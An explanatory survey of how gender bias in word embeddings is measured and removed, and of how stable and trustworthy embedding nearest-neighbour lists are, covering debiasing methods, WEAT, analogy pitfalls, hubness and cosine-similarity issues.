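When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations along the she minus he axis, the female end began with homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian and socialite, and the male end with maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher and captain. Ten crowd workers rated how stereotyped each occupation was. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the axis, so the axis captures part of what people regard as a stereotype, along with much else. GloVe vectors trained on web pages ranked the occupations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81, so the ranking isn't specific to one model.

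They also had a program look for word pairs that fit the pattern "she is to x as he is to y". It scored each pair by

cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

The limit of 1 means that x and y are at most 60 degrees apart, which keeps them related in meaning. Ten crowd workers judged each of the 150 best pairs. A majority rated 72 pairs as appropriate analogies, such as queen–king, and 29 as reflecting a stereotype, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon. The paper gives the cut-off as five votes out of ten, but its appendix lists 38 stereotyped pairs with at least five votes and 29 with at least six. The stereotyped share is therefore 25% if ties count and 19% if they don't. This share applies only to the pairs most nearly parallel to she minus he, out of several hundred million possible pairs, and is not an estimate for word pairs in general.

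### Direct and indirect bias

Direct bias measures how far words that should be neutral lean along g. For a set N of such words,

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c,

where c sets the strictness. With c = 0, any overlap with g counts as full bias; with c = 1, the score is the average size of the overlap. For 327 occupations and c = 1, Bolukbasi and colleagues got 0.08 and concluded that many occupation words have a substantial gender component. For comparison, vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. That is only a rough baseline, but it suggests that the typical occupation leans slightly and that the striking examples come from the ends of the list.

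Indirect bias concerns two neutral words. Split each vector into its part along g and the remainder w⊥ = w − (w·g)g. The share of the similarity between w and v that is due to gender is then

β(w, v) = (w·v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w·v).

Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this fraction, β, on the axis from "football" to "softball". The five occupations furthest towards softball were pitcher (−1%), bookkeeper (20%), receptionist (67%), registered nurse (29%) and waitress (35%). At the football end, footballer scored 2% and businessman 31%. The low score for pitcher and the high score for receptionist fit common sense, because pitchers play softball and receptionists have no special connection with it. Kumar and colleagues later used the same fraction to count gendered neighbours.

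The 67% should be interpreted carefully because β is a fraction of a similarity that may itself be small. If two words have components of 0.3 and 0.2 along g and their cosine is 0.09, β is 64%. With the same components and a cosine of 0.6, β is only 4%. "Receptionist" and "softball" are presumably not very similar, so gender may explain most of a weak association.

### Removing the direction

The full debiasing procedure has two steps. The first, neutralising, takes every word outside a list of gender-specific ones and replaces its vector with

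(w − w_g) / |w − w_g|, where w_g = (w·g)g.

This is the subtraction that whatlies performs, followed by rescaling to length 1. The second step, equalising, applies to pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather". If μ is the average of the two vectors, μ_g its part along g, and ν = μ − μ_g, then each word in the pair becomes

ν + √(1 − |ν|²) · (w_g − μ_g) / |w_g − μ_g|.

The two words now differ only in their components along g, which are equal in size and opposite in sign. A neutralised word like "babysit" has no component along g, so it is the same distance from both. Equalising the pair also removes their other differences, including the legal sense of "grandfather".

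A softer version looks for one matrix T, applied to all vectors, that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(Tg)‖².

Here W holds all the word vectors as columns, and N holds the neutral ones. The first term penalises changes in the dot products between words, the second penalises the neutral words' components along g, and λ (0.2 in the experiment) sets the balance between the two terms. This method removed fewer stereotypes than the hard version.

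After hard debiasing, the share of stereotyped pairs in a newly generated top 150 fell from 19% to 6%, or from 25% to 9% with the five-vote cut-off. Scores on standard word similarity and analogy tests hardly changed.

The result also depends on which words the procedure leaves unchanged. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions and used a classifier to expand the list to 6,449. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, point out that the longer list includes "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" but not "godfather". They tested whether known analogies still held after debiasing, rather than generating new ones. Debiasing with this list was meant to remove stereotyped analogies and keep appropriate ones, but among strongly gendered analogies it preserved 80.0% of the stereotyped ones and only 16.5% of the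 appropriate ones.

They then built a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as doctor minus midwife, and debiased only words that leaned further along that direction than along the definitional one. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones. The subtraction was the same in both cases, so the difference in results came from the word list.

### Clusters and neighbours after debiasing

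All these scores depend on gendered words or on g itself. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether neutral words still group by gender after g is removed. They used hard-debiased word2vec and GN-GloVe. GN-GloVe, a method by Zhao and colleagues, changes GloVe's training so that most gender information collects in the last coordinate, which the user can then delete.

After removing words that are gendered by definition, they took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that leaned most towards "she" in the original vectors. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divided these 1,000 words into two groups without information about gender. It places two centres, assigns each word to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its words and repeats until nothing changes. Before debiasing, the groups matched the words' gender almost perfectly. Afterwards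 they still matched for 92.5% of the words in one model and 85.6% in the other, compared with about 50% by chance. The t-SNE plots show the same words before and after debiasing, coloured by gender. The percentages come from clustering the vectors, so they don't depend on how t-SNE arranges the points.

In a second test, Gonen and Goldberg used a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. They trained it on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and had it predict the original gender of the other 4,000.

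They also proposed a new measure of a single word's bias, the percentage of its k nearest neighbours that were male-leaning in the original vectors. After debiasing, "nurse" may be equally far from "he" and "she" but still have "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" as neighbours. A user can calculate the measure from a neighbour list without drawing a plot, and the Fair Embedding Engine includes it as "Percent Male Neighbours". To see whether the measure still reflected the old bias, they correlated it with each word's original position on the gender axis.

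| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match gender (1,000 words) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier correct (4,000 new words) | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour share and original bias, correlation | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same for professions only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that both methods mostly hide the bias. They think the gender direction is a good way to measure a word's gender association but doesn't produce that association.

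### Why the neighbour lists hardly move

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. For two vectors of length 1, the cosine has two parts:

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥.

Neutralising deletes the first part and rescales the second. For two occupations with the typical gender component of 0.08, the first part is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, so a similarity of 0.600 becomes (0.600 − 0.0064) / (1 − 0.0064), or 0.597. This change will rarely alter a neighbour list. For two very gendered words with components of 0.3, the similarity would drop from 0.600 to 0.560, which could move a neighbour down several places but is unlikely to send it to another part of the space. The "maid" list from whatlies shows the same thing on a small scale.

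Hard debiasing affects explicitly gendered neighbours differently. It removes the component of "nurse" along g but leaves the large component of "woman" intact, so the product of the two no longer contributes to their similarity. "Woman" can therefore fall far down the neighbour list for "nurse" while "midwife" stays near the top.

Ethayarajh and colleagues derive a related explanation from how the vectors are trained. Word2vec and GloVe in effect approximate a large table M of how strongly each word is associated with each neighbouring word. They count a word w as unbiased with respect to "man" and "woman" if its entries in M for those two words are equal. If the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and each word's neighbour vector is the same multiple λ of its main vector, the difference between those entries is λ w·(man − woman). Subtracting the component of w along man − woman makes this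 difference zero. Debiasing w this way is then equivalent to training on a text in which w is equally associated with both words.

The guarantee covers only the word pairs used to define the gender directions. The difference between "policeman" and "policewoman" may point in a different direction, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why gender clusters remain after debiasing. Their proof also requires that the vectors not be rescaled to length 1 and that every direction the pairs span be removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues rescaled their vectors and removed only the first principal component, so the theorem does not cover the standard procedure.

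### Gender or topic?

It is less clear what the surviving clusters consist of. The 1,000 words are the most extreme 4% of the word2vec vocabulary. For hard-debiased word2vec, the female list begins with "petite", "mums", "bra", "breastfeeding" and "sassy", and the male list with "rookie", "burly", "hero", "training camp" and "journeyman". Even the mildest entries include "watercolors", "sew" and "diets" in the female list and "teammates" and "knee surgery" in the male list. A program that split this vocabulary into two groups would probably separate sport from family and fashion, which largely coincides with gender in news articles.

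Repeating the experiment with another direction would help separate the two explanations. One could build an axis from pairs unrelated to gender, such as sea and land, take the 500 words at each end, subtract the axis and cluster again. If those groups also stayed about 90% intact, the gender result would reflect how word vectors work in general, with any contrast that matters in the text affecting many directions. Gonen and Goldberg report no such control. Their result still shows that subtracting g doesn't produce gender-neutral vectors, but it doesn't establish how much of each cluster is due to stereotype.

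The professions are better evidence, because nobody chose them for being extreme. Hard debiasing lowered the correlation between their neighbour share and original bias from 0.747 to 0.606. Squaring these figures shows that the shared variance fell from 56% to 37%, a larger effect than Gonen and Goldberg's word "superficial" implies. For GN-GloVe, the shared variance fell from 67% to 63%, so the description seems fair there.

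Bolukbasi and colleagues had already acknowledged that "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both associated with men, would be related even in a world without stereotypes. Removing every trace of gender from the vectors would probably also remove much of what they encode about mathematics, sport and clothes.

For some uses, it hardly matters whether words lie close together because of gender or because of topic. Gonen and Goldberg worry about a program that learns to screen résumés from biased past decisions. If certain words separate women's résumés from men's, the program can use those words in either case.

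### Methods aimed at the neighbours

Kumar and colleagues responded with a method that changes the neighbourhoods directly. For each neutral word, their program looks for a new vector that minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

- its average similarity to those of the word's 100 original neighbours with a β above 0.05 (weight 1/8)
- its departure from the original vector (weight 6/8)
- its component along g (weight 1/8)

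With the 0.05 threshold, the weighted share of gendered neighbours fell from 3.8% in ordinary GloVe to 0.6%. Hard debiasing lowered the share to 1.5%, while GN-GloVe raised it to 5.2%. The figure for hard debiasing is compatible with the finding that neighbour lists hardly change, because this count includes only the few neighbours whose closeness depends on g. Gonen and Goldberg count every neighbour that leans male, whatever the reason it is close.

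The new method also has an advantage on this score because it pushes away neighbours above the same threshold that the score uses. Individual ranks are a slightly more independent check. "Mother" dropped to 144th among the neighbours of "nurse" and "man" to 212th among those of "farmer", both much lower than after hard debiasing. But "woman" fell only to 97th for "nurse", a smaller drop than under hard debiasing. Some useful neighbours also fell, with "nursing" going from 3rd to 9th for "nurse" and "officer" from 4th to 15th for "captain". Kumar and colleagues didn't repeat the clustering test, which would have been the most direct reply.

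They also tested a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, in sentences like "The doctor called the nurse because she wanted a vaccine." With ordinary GloVe, the program scored 30.2 points higher when the correct answer fitted the gender stereotype than when it went against it. The gap was 15.7 points with hard-debiased vectors and 0.4 with the new vectors. Hard debiasing therefore roughly halved the gap, even though it left most neighbourhoods in place. These results come from one program and one set of sentences, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable link between bias in embeddings and bias in the programs that use them across hundreds of models.

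Another approach, counterfactual data substitution, changes the text before training. It swaps gendered words such as "he" and "she" with a probability of one half, so that "nurse" appears about equally often with both. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) compares this with a new method for indirect bias. Neither was consistently better on the gender scores of individual career and home words, though swapping produced the least gendered vectors slightly more often. The paper also points out that an indirect association between two neutral words is undesirable only in aggregate. By that standard, showing bias requires an average over many word pairs, and a plot in which "receptionist" lies near "homemaker" is not enough.

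### The dispute over analogies

The most famous evidence of bias in word vectors is an analogy, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". To complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", the usual program looks for the word d that maximises

cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man) + cos(d, doctor).

The analogy method then ignores the three query words, because it was designed for puzzles that expect four different words. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the method therefore cannot give the unbiased answer "doctor" when asked "man is to doctor as woman is to". They removed the restriction and repeated the famous queries on the Google News vectors. "He is to doctor as she is to" gave "doctor" instead of "nurse", and the answer for "computer programmer" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

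Without the restriction on returning input words, the program that answers "doctor" also answers that man is to king as woman is to king, and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. Because an unrestricted program tends to return one of its input words, "doctor" is as uninformative about bias in the vectors as "nurse".

The generated pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues avoid the choice of a query word, but they exclude identical words too, because the difference between a word and itself has no direction. Nissim and colleagues used the same formula to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to ..." while varying the vocabulary and the distance limit:

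| Most frequent words searched | Limit 0.8 | Limit 1.0 | Limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |

The original settings were 50,000 words and a limit of 1.0. The 50,000-word vocabulary narrowly excluded "gynecologist", which is the 51,839th most frequent word. The word also shows how unclear the question is, since "woman" could refer to the doctor or to the patient.

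Selective reporting makes the problem worse. In 2019, Manzini and colleagues published the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". They told Nissim and colleagues that they had accidentally run the query backwards, so the vectors had paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". A later version of the Manzini paper replaced the examples, but one of the new answers, "warzone", ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues reran the query.

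They don't dispute that word vectors contain human biases. They object to using analogies as evidence, and that objection doesn't apply to the ranking of occupations or the neighbour counts.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

A more systematic approach is to compare lists of words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled their test on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect associations that people may not report or even notice. It takes two lists of target words, X and Y (such as male and female names), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (such as career and family words). Each target word w gets a score:

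s(w) = mean cosine with A − mean cosine with B.

The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all target words).

To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, the program randomly reassigns the target words to X and Y and records how often the difference is at least as large. Two lists of eight names allow 12,870 such divisions. Using vectors trained on web text, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of biases known from the psychological test.

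Gonen and Goldberg ran three of these comparisons on the hard-debiased vectors, with names such as Amy and Paul as targets. The associations remained for family and career words (p close to 0), arts and mathematics words (p = 0.00016), and arts and science words (p = 0.047, barely significant). Gonen and Goldberg report no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the debiasing weakened these associations.

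The test is sensitive to the choice of words. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0. These extreme figures come from using single words. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so the effect size d is always 2 or −2, however small the gap, and two targets can be swapped in only one way. Longer lists remove this artefact, but any list that happens to contain unusual words could still switch the result from male to female.

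Word frequency also distorts the score, because cosine divides by vector length, which in word2vec varies with how common a word is. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a word with equal associations to two attribute words scores zero only if those two words are equally frequent. This is roughly true of "man" and "woman" but may not be true of lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that researchers first used the test to show that biases exist in vectors, and later to predict bias elsewhere, "via a somewhat muddy logical journey".

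As an alternative, Ethayarajh and colleagues take the dot product of a word's unscaled vector with a gender direction of length 1. They can calculate a matching score from word counts alone, and comparing the two can show whether a bias comes from the text or from the training. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were on average no more gendered than in the text (0.119 against 0.125). For 68 stereotyped words, the average rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. The score for "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047 on the female side. This is probably because word2vec also brings together words that merely share contexts, so the words that appear near both "nurse" and "woman" draw the two vectors closer. The exact increase is uncertain because the comparison relies on two estimated constants.

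The new score still requires choosing words. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect the choice of pair to matter little as long as the pairs have similar differences, but *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* warns that it can change the scores considerably, and reports the minimum, median and maximum over all pairings. The word lists can also carry their own biases, as Antoniak and Mimno argued, and they recommend examining how a list came about before using it. Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) set out to reproduce their study in *[Re] Badder Seeds*.

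*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a program that generates bias tests automatically, because a US expert might never think to test Indian surnames for caste bias. Crowd workers found the resulting associations largely consistent with human stereotypes of race, gender, religion and age. However, the names in that study came from the US Social Security Administration, so the program could still miss groups whose names are rare in the United States.

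## Tests of how reliable neighbour lists are

A program makes a neighbour list by comparing the full vectors, so the list can't lose neighbours the way a flat plot can. A fast search index may skip a few, depending on its settings. The list's reliability still depends on the vectors and the distance formula. Retraining the model can change the vectors, some items appear in lists all over the space for purely geometric reasons, and the measured distance can reflect things other than meaning.

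### Retraining on the same texts

Historians and social scientists often read neighbour lists as evidence about the people who wrote a collection of texts. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, tested whether such lists can bear that weight. They used six fairly small collections: opinions from two US appeals courts, articles from two sections of the New York Times, and posts from two Reddit forums. They trained word2vec, GloVe and two older methods on each, 50 times in each of three settings:

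- the same documents in the same order, so that only the program's own randomness could cause differences
- the same documents in a random order
- a bootstrap sample, which draws as many documents as the collection contains but returns each to the pool after drawing it, so that some appear several times and about 37% not at all

Changing the order made little difference. Resampling made the cosines vary more for all four methods, though the increase was smallest for the method that already varied most.

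Neighbour lists can change greatly when a model is trained on a different sample of the same texts. Antoniak and Mimno print the ten words nearest to "pregnancy" in seven word2vec models, each trained on a different resample of the same court's opinions. No word appears in all seven lists, and two lists share 2.3 words on average. The first includes "viability", "abortion" and "fetus", the fifth "incarceration", "visit" and "arrival", and the seventh "stepfather", "groin" and "panic". A researcher who trained only one model could have linked pregnancy to abortion law or to prisons, depending on the sample. The lists for "evolution", from GloVe models of a science forum, are more stable. Two lists share 7.6 words on average, and "selection", "natural", "evolutionary" and "convergent" appear in all seven.

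The court collection contains more text than the forum (about 20 million words against 15 million). But a court opinion averages 2,108 words and a forum post 44, so leaving out one opinion can remove most uses of a rare word. Antoniak and Mimno found that resampling whole documents caused more variation than resampling sentences, which fits this explanation. The two examples also come from different training methods, so document length may not explain the whole contrast.

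In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) studied how embeddings change with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They defined a word's stability as the percentage of its ten nearest neighbours that two models share. The word "international" had a stability of 40% across three word2vec models trained on the same newspaper arts articles with different seeds.

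One study compared the neighbours of 2,521 words across models that differed in text, training method, vector length or seed. Average stability was 47% for numerals, 30% for nouns and 22% for punctuation marks. These averages overstate how much a new seed alone changes the neighbours, because many comparisons were between models trained on different texts. When the texts came from the same domain, GloVe was the most stable method and word2vec was much less stable. Choosing common words does little to ensure stable neighbours. Frequency correlated with stability, but dropping it from a regression that included the other factors left the explained variance at 30%.

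Embeddings trained on large collections vary less between runs. In Rettenmeier's repeated runs on the English Wikipedia, the cosine between "cat" and "dog" changed by only about 0.004. Even so, two neighbours whose cosines differ by less than that can swap places, and one can drop off the end of a list.

Resampling can also make a word look stable when the model fits it poorly. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024), which calculates standard errors for GloVe cosines without retraining, gives the example of a word that is rare but used in the same way in many documents. Every resample yields similar, sparse counts for it.

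### Hubs

Suppose "caregiver" is among the ten neighbours of "nurse". How much this reveals about nurses depends on how many other lists contain "caregiver".

For an item x, let N_k(x) be the number of other items that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Each item fills k places, so the average of N_k is exactly k. If closeness were roughly mutual, most items would score near k. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, show that in high dimensions a few items, the hubs, score far above it. They measure the imbalance by the skewness of N_k,

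S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³,

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and grows when a few values lie far above the rest. For 10,000 random points, Euclidean distance and k = 5, it rose steeply with dimension:

| Dimensions | Uniform data | Normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 20 | 1.541 | 2.055 |
| 100 | 5.445 | 19.210 |

The cause lies in the distance formula. If we measure coordinates from the centre of the data, the squared distance between a query q and an item x is

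|q|² + |x|² − 2 q·x.

The term |x|² is the same for every query, so an item near the centre has an advantage in every list. In three dimensions this advantage hardly matters, because most queries have close neighbours on their own side of the cloud. In 100 dimensions nearly all points lie far from the centre and from each other. The nearest neighbours are then only slightly nearer than everything else, so a small constant advantage can decide which items get on the list.

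Radovanović and colleagues compare a point at the usual distance from the centre with one that is two standard deviations closer. In normally distributed data, the closer point's average distance to the other points is about 0.6 lower in three dimensions and nearly 1 lower in 100 dimensions, while the spread of the distances barely changes. They prove that, beyond some dimension, this gap keeps growing as dimensions are added.

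Real data have fewer independent directions than coordinates, which weakens the effect. Across 50 data sets, the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with an estimate of the number of independent directions. Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to be near the centre of their own cluster. Because the average number of lists a point appears in is fixed, where there are hubs there are also antihubs, which appear in few lists or none. Someone who explores a space by clicking from neighbour to neighbour may never come across them.

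Recent retrieval models have the same problem. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 text passages and recorded the top ten for each. In a variant that represents a passage by the vector of a single special token, 97.45% of the passages never appeared, whereas filling the 69,800 places at random would leave out about half. The remaining 2,550 or so passages filled all the places, appearing about 27 times each on average. Averaging over all tokens also produced severe hubs, but HypRAG's own averaging method reduced the skewness to a quarter of the level seen with that approach.

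In models that put images and text in one space, a single hub caption can score highly against many unrelated images, a result *MINER* (2026) attributes to Deguchi and colleagues. Images and texts also tend to form separate clusters in these models. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) describes this separation as a known property of CLIP, a widely used image–text model. A neighbour list drawn from a mixed collection may therefore reflect whether items are images or texts as much as it reflects their content.

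The simplest corrections penalise items that are close to everything. One of them, cross-domain similarity local scaling, replaces the cosine with

2 cos(q, x) − r(q) − r(x),

where r is an item's average cosine with its own k nearest neighbours (on the other side, if the query and the items come from different collections). Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.70 with a hub and 0.66 with an ordinary item, and r is 0.68 for the hub and 0.55 for the other. Leaving out r(q), which is the same for both, the hub scores 1.40 − 0.68 = 0.72 and the ordinary item 1.32 − 0.55 = 0.77, so the ordinary item moves ahead. *MINER* prefers this method because its only setting is k, and results hardly depend on it. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) rescales the similarities in a different way and reports that this restrains the largest hubs better than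 an older correction did.

Some hubs are legitimate. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) finds that the hubs in language models' next-word predictions are frequent words that suit the context, and a good model should predict those words often.

### Crowded vectors and dominant coordinates

Many embeddings lie in a narrow cone, which is much tighter in some models than in others. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the average cosine between two texts was 0.3 to 0.5 for SBERT, a popular family of sentence models, and much higher for DeBERTa, a general language model. The cone can also differ within one model. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests that recent models that take an instruction with the text spread their vectors more for some tasks than for others.

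A cone on its own squeezes cosines into a narrower range but need not change the order of a neighbour list. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.2, and the same vector of length 3, at a right angle to both, is added to each. Their cosine becomes (9 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.92. For a pair that started at 0.8, it becomes 0.98. The second pair is still closer, but a reader would be wrong to take 0.92 as a sign of strong similarity.

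Neighbour lists based on cosine similarity go wrong when a coordinate is large and varies between items. Suppose the query is (10, 1, 0) and only the last two numbers carry meaning. Item b = (2, 1, 0) matches the query exactly in those two, while item a = (10, 0, 1) differs in both. Yet a ranks above b, with a cosine of 0.990 against 0.934, because the first coordinate dominates the calculation.

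*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 similarity measures on 19 text models and seven data sets of sentence pairs. Parupudi calls a model crowded if a single coordinate holds more than 1% of the total variance. On the ten well-spread models, the best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the correct answers by 0.001 on average. On the nine crowded models the gain was 0.055, and a measure that compares only the rank order of the coordinates gave nearly all of that gain. Removing the dominant directions restored most of what cosine had lost on crowded models and changed little on the rest, but Parupudi points out that it also deletes any other information in those directions.

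Most of the models trained for search and similarity were well spread, which helps people who inspect them. E5-Mistral was an exception, with a crowded space even though its training used cosine. The experiment scored given pairs of sentences and did not compare neighbour lists, so it does not show how many neighbours would change.

Mu and Viswanath, as summarised in *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), found that the dominant directions in word vectors mostly encode how common a word is. Common words can therefore end up near each other whatever they mean. Mu and Viswanath correct for this by subtracting the average vector and removing the first few principal components. The problem persists in larger models. *Kronecker Embeddings* examined six, and GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as uneven as the next worst.

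High frequency can also lower the cosine between similar items. In a regression on 2,710 pairs with the same meaning, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that the cosine fell by 0.0096 each time a word's frequency doubled. A word a thousand times as common as another would therefore have cosines about 0.1 lower, which is enough to reorder a neighbour list.

### When training leaves the cosine undetermined

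*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises the more basic objection that the cosine between two items can change while a model's predictions stay the same. The paper studies recommendation models that give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item by the dot product of the two. For example, two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying every film's first coordinate by 3 and dividing every user's first coordinate by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the two films become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Dividing the films' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the users' by 3 instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

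Whether training rules out such rescaling depends on the penalty it uses to keep the numbers small. Let X be the table of who watched what, with XA the user vectors and B the item vectors. One common objective minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖².

Steck and colleagues study two objectives for training a model with two matrices of vectors, A and B. The first uses only their product ABᵀ, so it does not change if A is replaced with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any diagonal matrix D with no zeros on its diagonal. With as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the cosine between every two different items exactly 0. The second objective has the penalty λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which applies to each set of vectors separately and so allows only one scaling, though the paper leaves open whether that scaling gives the best similarities. In a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, scalings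 that were equally valid for the first objective gave very different distance maps.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to how the model is trained. If a suitable objective keeps all vectors at length 1, they can no longer be rescaled freely. This seems right for models that learn with cosine, such as EmbeddingGemma 2. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not fix a model trained on plain dot products, because cosine ignores length. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8 both before and after scaling.

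Word2vec's loss depends only on dot products between two sets of vectors, so in principle it allows the same rescaling. Yet Rettenmeier's runs repeatedly gave almost the same cosine for "cat" and "dog". The usual initialization and training procedure apparently leads to one scaling, even though the loss doesn't require it. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar problems, perhaps worse ones, but they tested only linear models.

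### Comparing the lists of two models

Coordinates from two models can't be compared directly, but neighbour lists can, provided both models cover the same items. Wendlandt and colleagues give neighbour lists for "international" from three models of arts articles. The first list is *metropolitan*, *national*, egyptian, *rhode*, *society*, debut, folk, reinstallation, chairwoman and philadelphia. The second is ballet, *metropolitan*, bard, chicago, *national*, state, exhibitions, *society*, whitney and *rhode*. These two lists share the four italicised words, or 40%. Their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists, is 4 / 16 = 0.25.

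| Models compared | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 10 | Jaccard, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.33 |

The two scales are easy to confuse. A Jaccard similarity of 0.33 sounds poor, but it means that half of each list survived.

The Embedding Comparator, a free web-based program, calculates the Jaccard similarity between each item's neighbour lists in two models, with an adjustable k set to 50 by default. For *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022) interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings. Eleven compared models by picking items and reading their neighbours, and many worried that their choice of items was arbitrary. The program instead sorts all items by similarity, with the least similar first. A histogram in the sidebar shows how the scores are distributed. Next to the sidebar, each item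 has a panel called a domino, which contains two small plots of its neighbours and lists of the neighbours that the models share and those that only one has.

In one example, the program compares word vectors before and after a model learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. "Bore" moved from near "bears" and "carry" to near "dull" and "waste". The numbers 2 to 4 moved towards negative words and 6 to 9 towards positive ones, because reviewers give marks out of ten.

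Another example compares vectors trained on English books from different decades. The typical Jaccard similarity was 40% between the 1950s and the 1990s, and 18% between the 1800s and the 1990s. With k = 50, that is about 29 and 15 shared neighbours. Boggust and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the language, but they don't report how much two models of the same decade would differ. In the arts articles, changing only the seed lowered the Jaccard similarity to about 25%, although vectors trained on a large collection of books should vary less. The drop in similarity as the decades get further apart is better evidence of language change than any single percentage, provided the older decades don't just contain less text.

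The paper also reports a study in which 15 people compared the oldest and newest vectors, half the time with the program and half with their usual code. The program shortened the average time to a first insight from 8 minutes 13 seconds to 1 minute 16 seconds and raised the average number of insights from 4.1 to 10.7. An insight was any meaningful similarity or difference that a participant pointed out, so the study measured how fast people form ideas. It did not test whether those ideas would still hold if the vectors were retrained.

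Emblaze, which runs inside a programmer's notebook, compares more than two models and looks for groups as well as single items. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022), in *Emblaze*, use 100 neighbours by default and calculate the share that changed,

1 − (shared neighbours) / k,

which is 0.6 for the first two "international" lists. As the points of a scatterplot glide from their places in one model to those in another, each leaves a line behind it, and the line is wider and darker if more of its neighbours changed. A point that crosses the plot but keeps its neighbours therefore leaves only a faint trail.

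Emblaze also groups items that gained and lost the same neighbours, and suggests these groups to the user. For example, drug-related words gained "weed" and "acid" as neighbours and lost "narcotic" and "amphetamines" when the vectors were trained on Twitter instead of Google News. The grouping helps users find tight clusters that move as a whole. Scores for single items hardly change in that case, because the members of the cluster keep each other as neighbours. Three researchers tried Emblaze on their own data and found it useful, but Sivaraman and colleagues did not compare it with another tool.

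### Checks before trusting a list

Anyone who can retrain the model should do so with several seeds and, if the study is about the texts themselves, on resampled documents. In the notes to their conference talk, Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging cosines over about 20 resamples. The same 20 models can also give a 90% interval for a distance. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) takes the second smallest and second largest of the 20 values as the ends of that interval. If the intervals of the 3rd and the 12th neighbour overlap widely, their order means little. Users of a commercial model can't retrain it, but they can rephrase the query in several ways or repeat it with another model, and keep the neighbours that recur.

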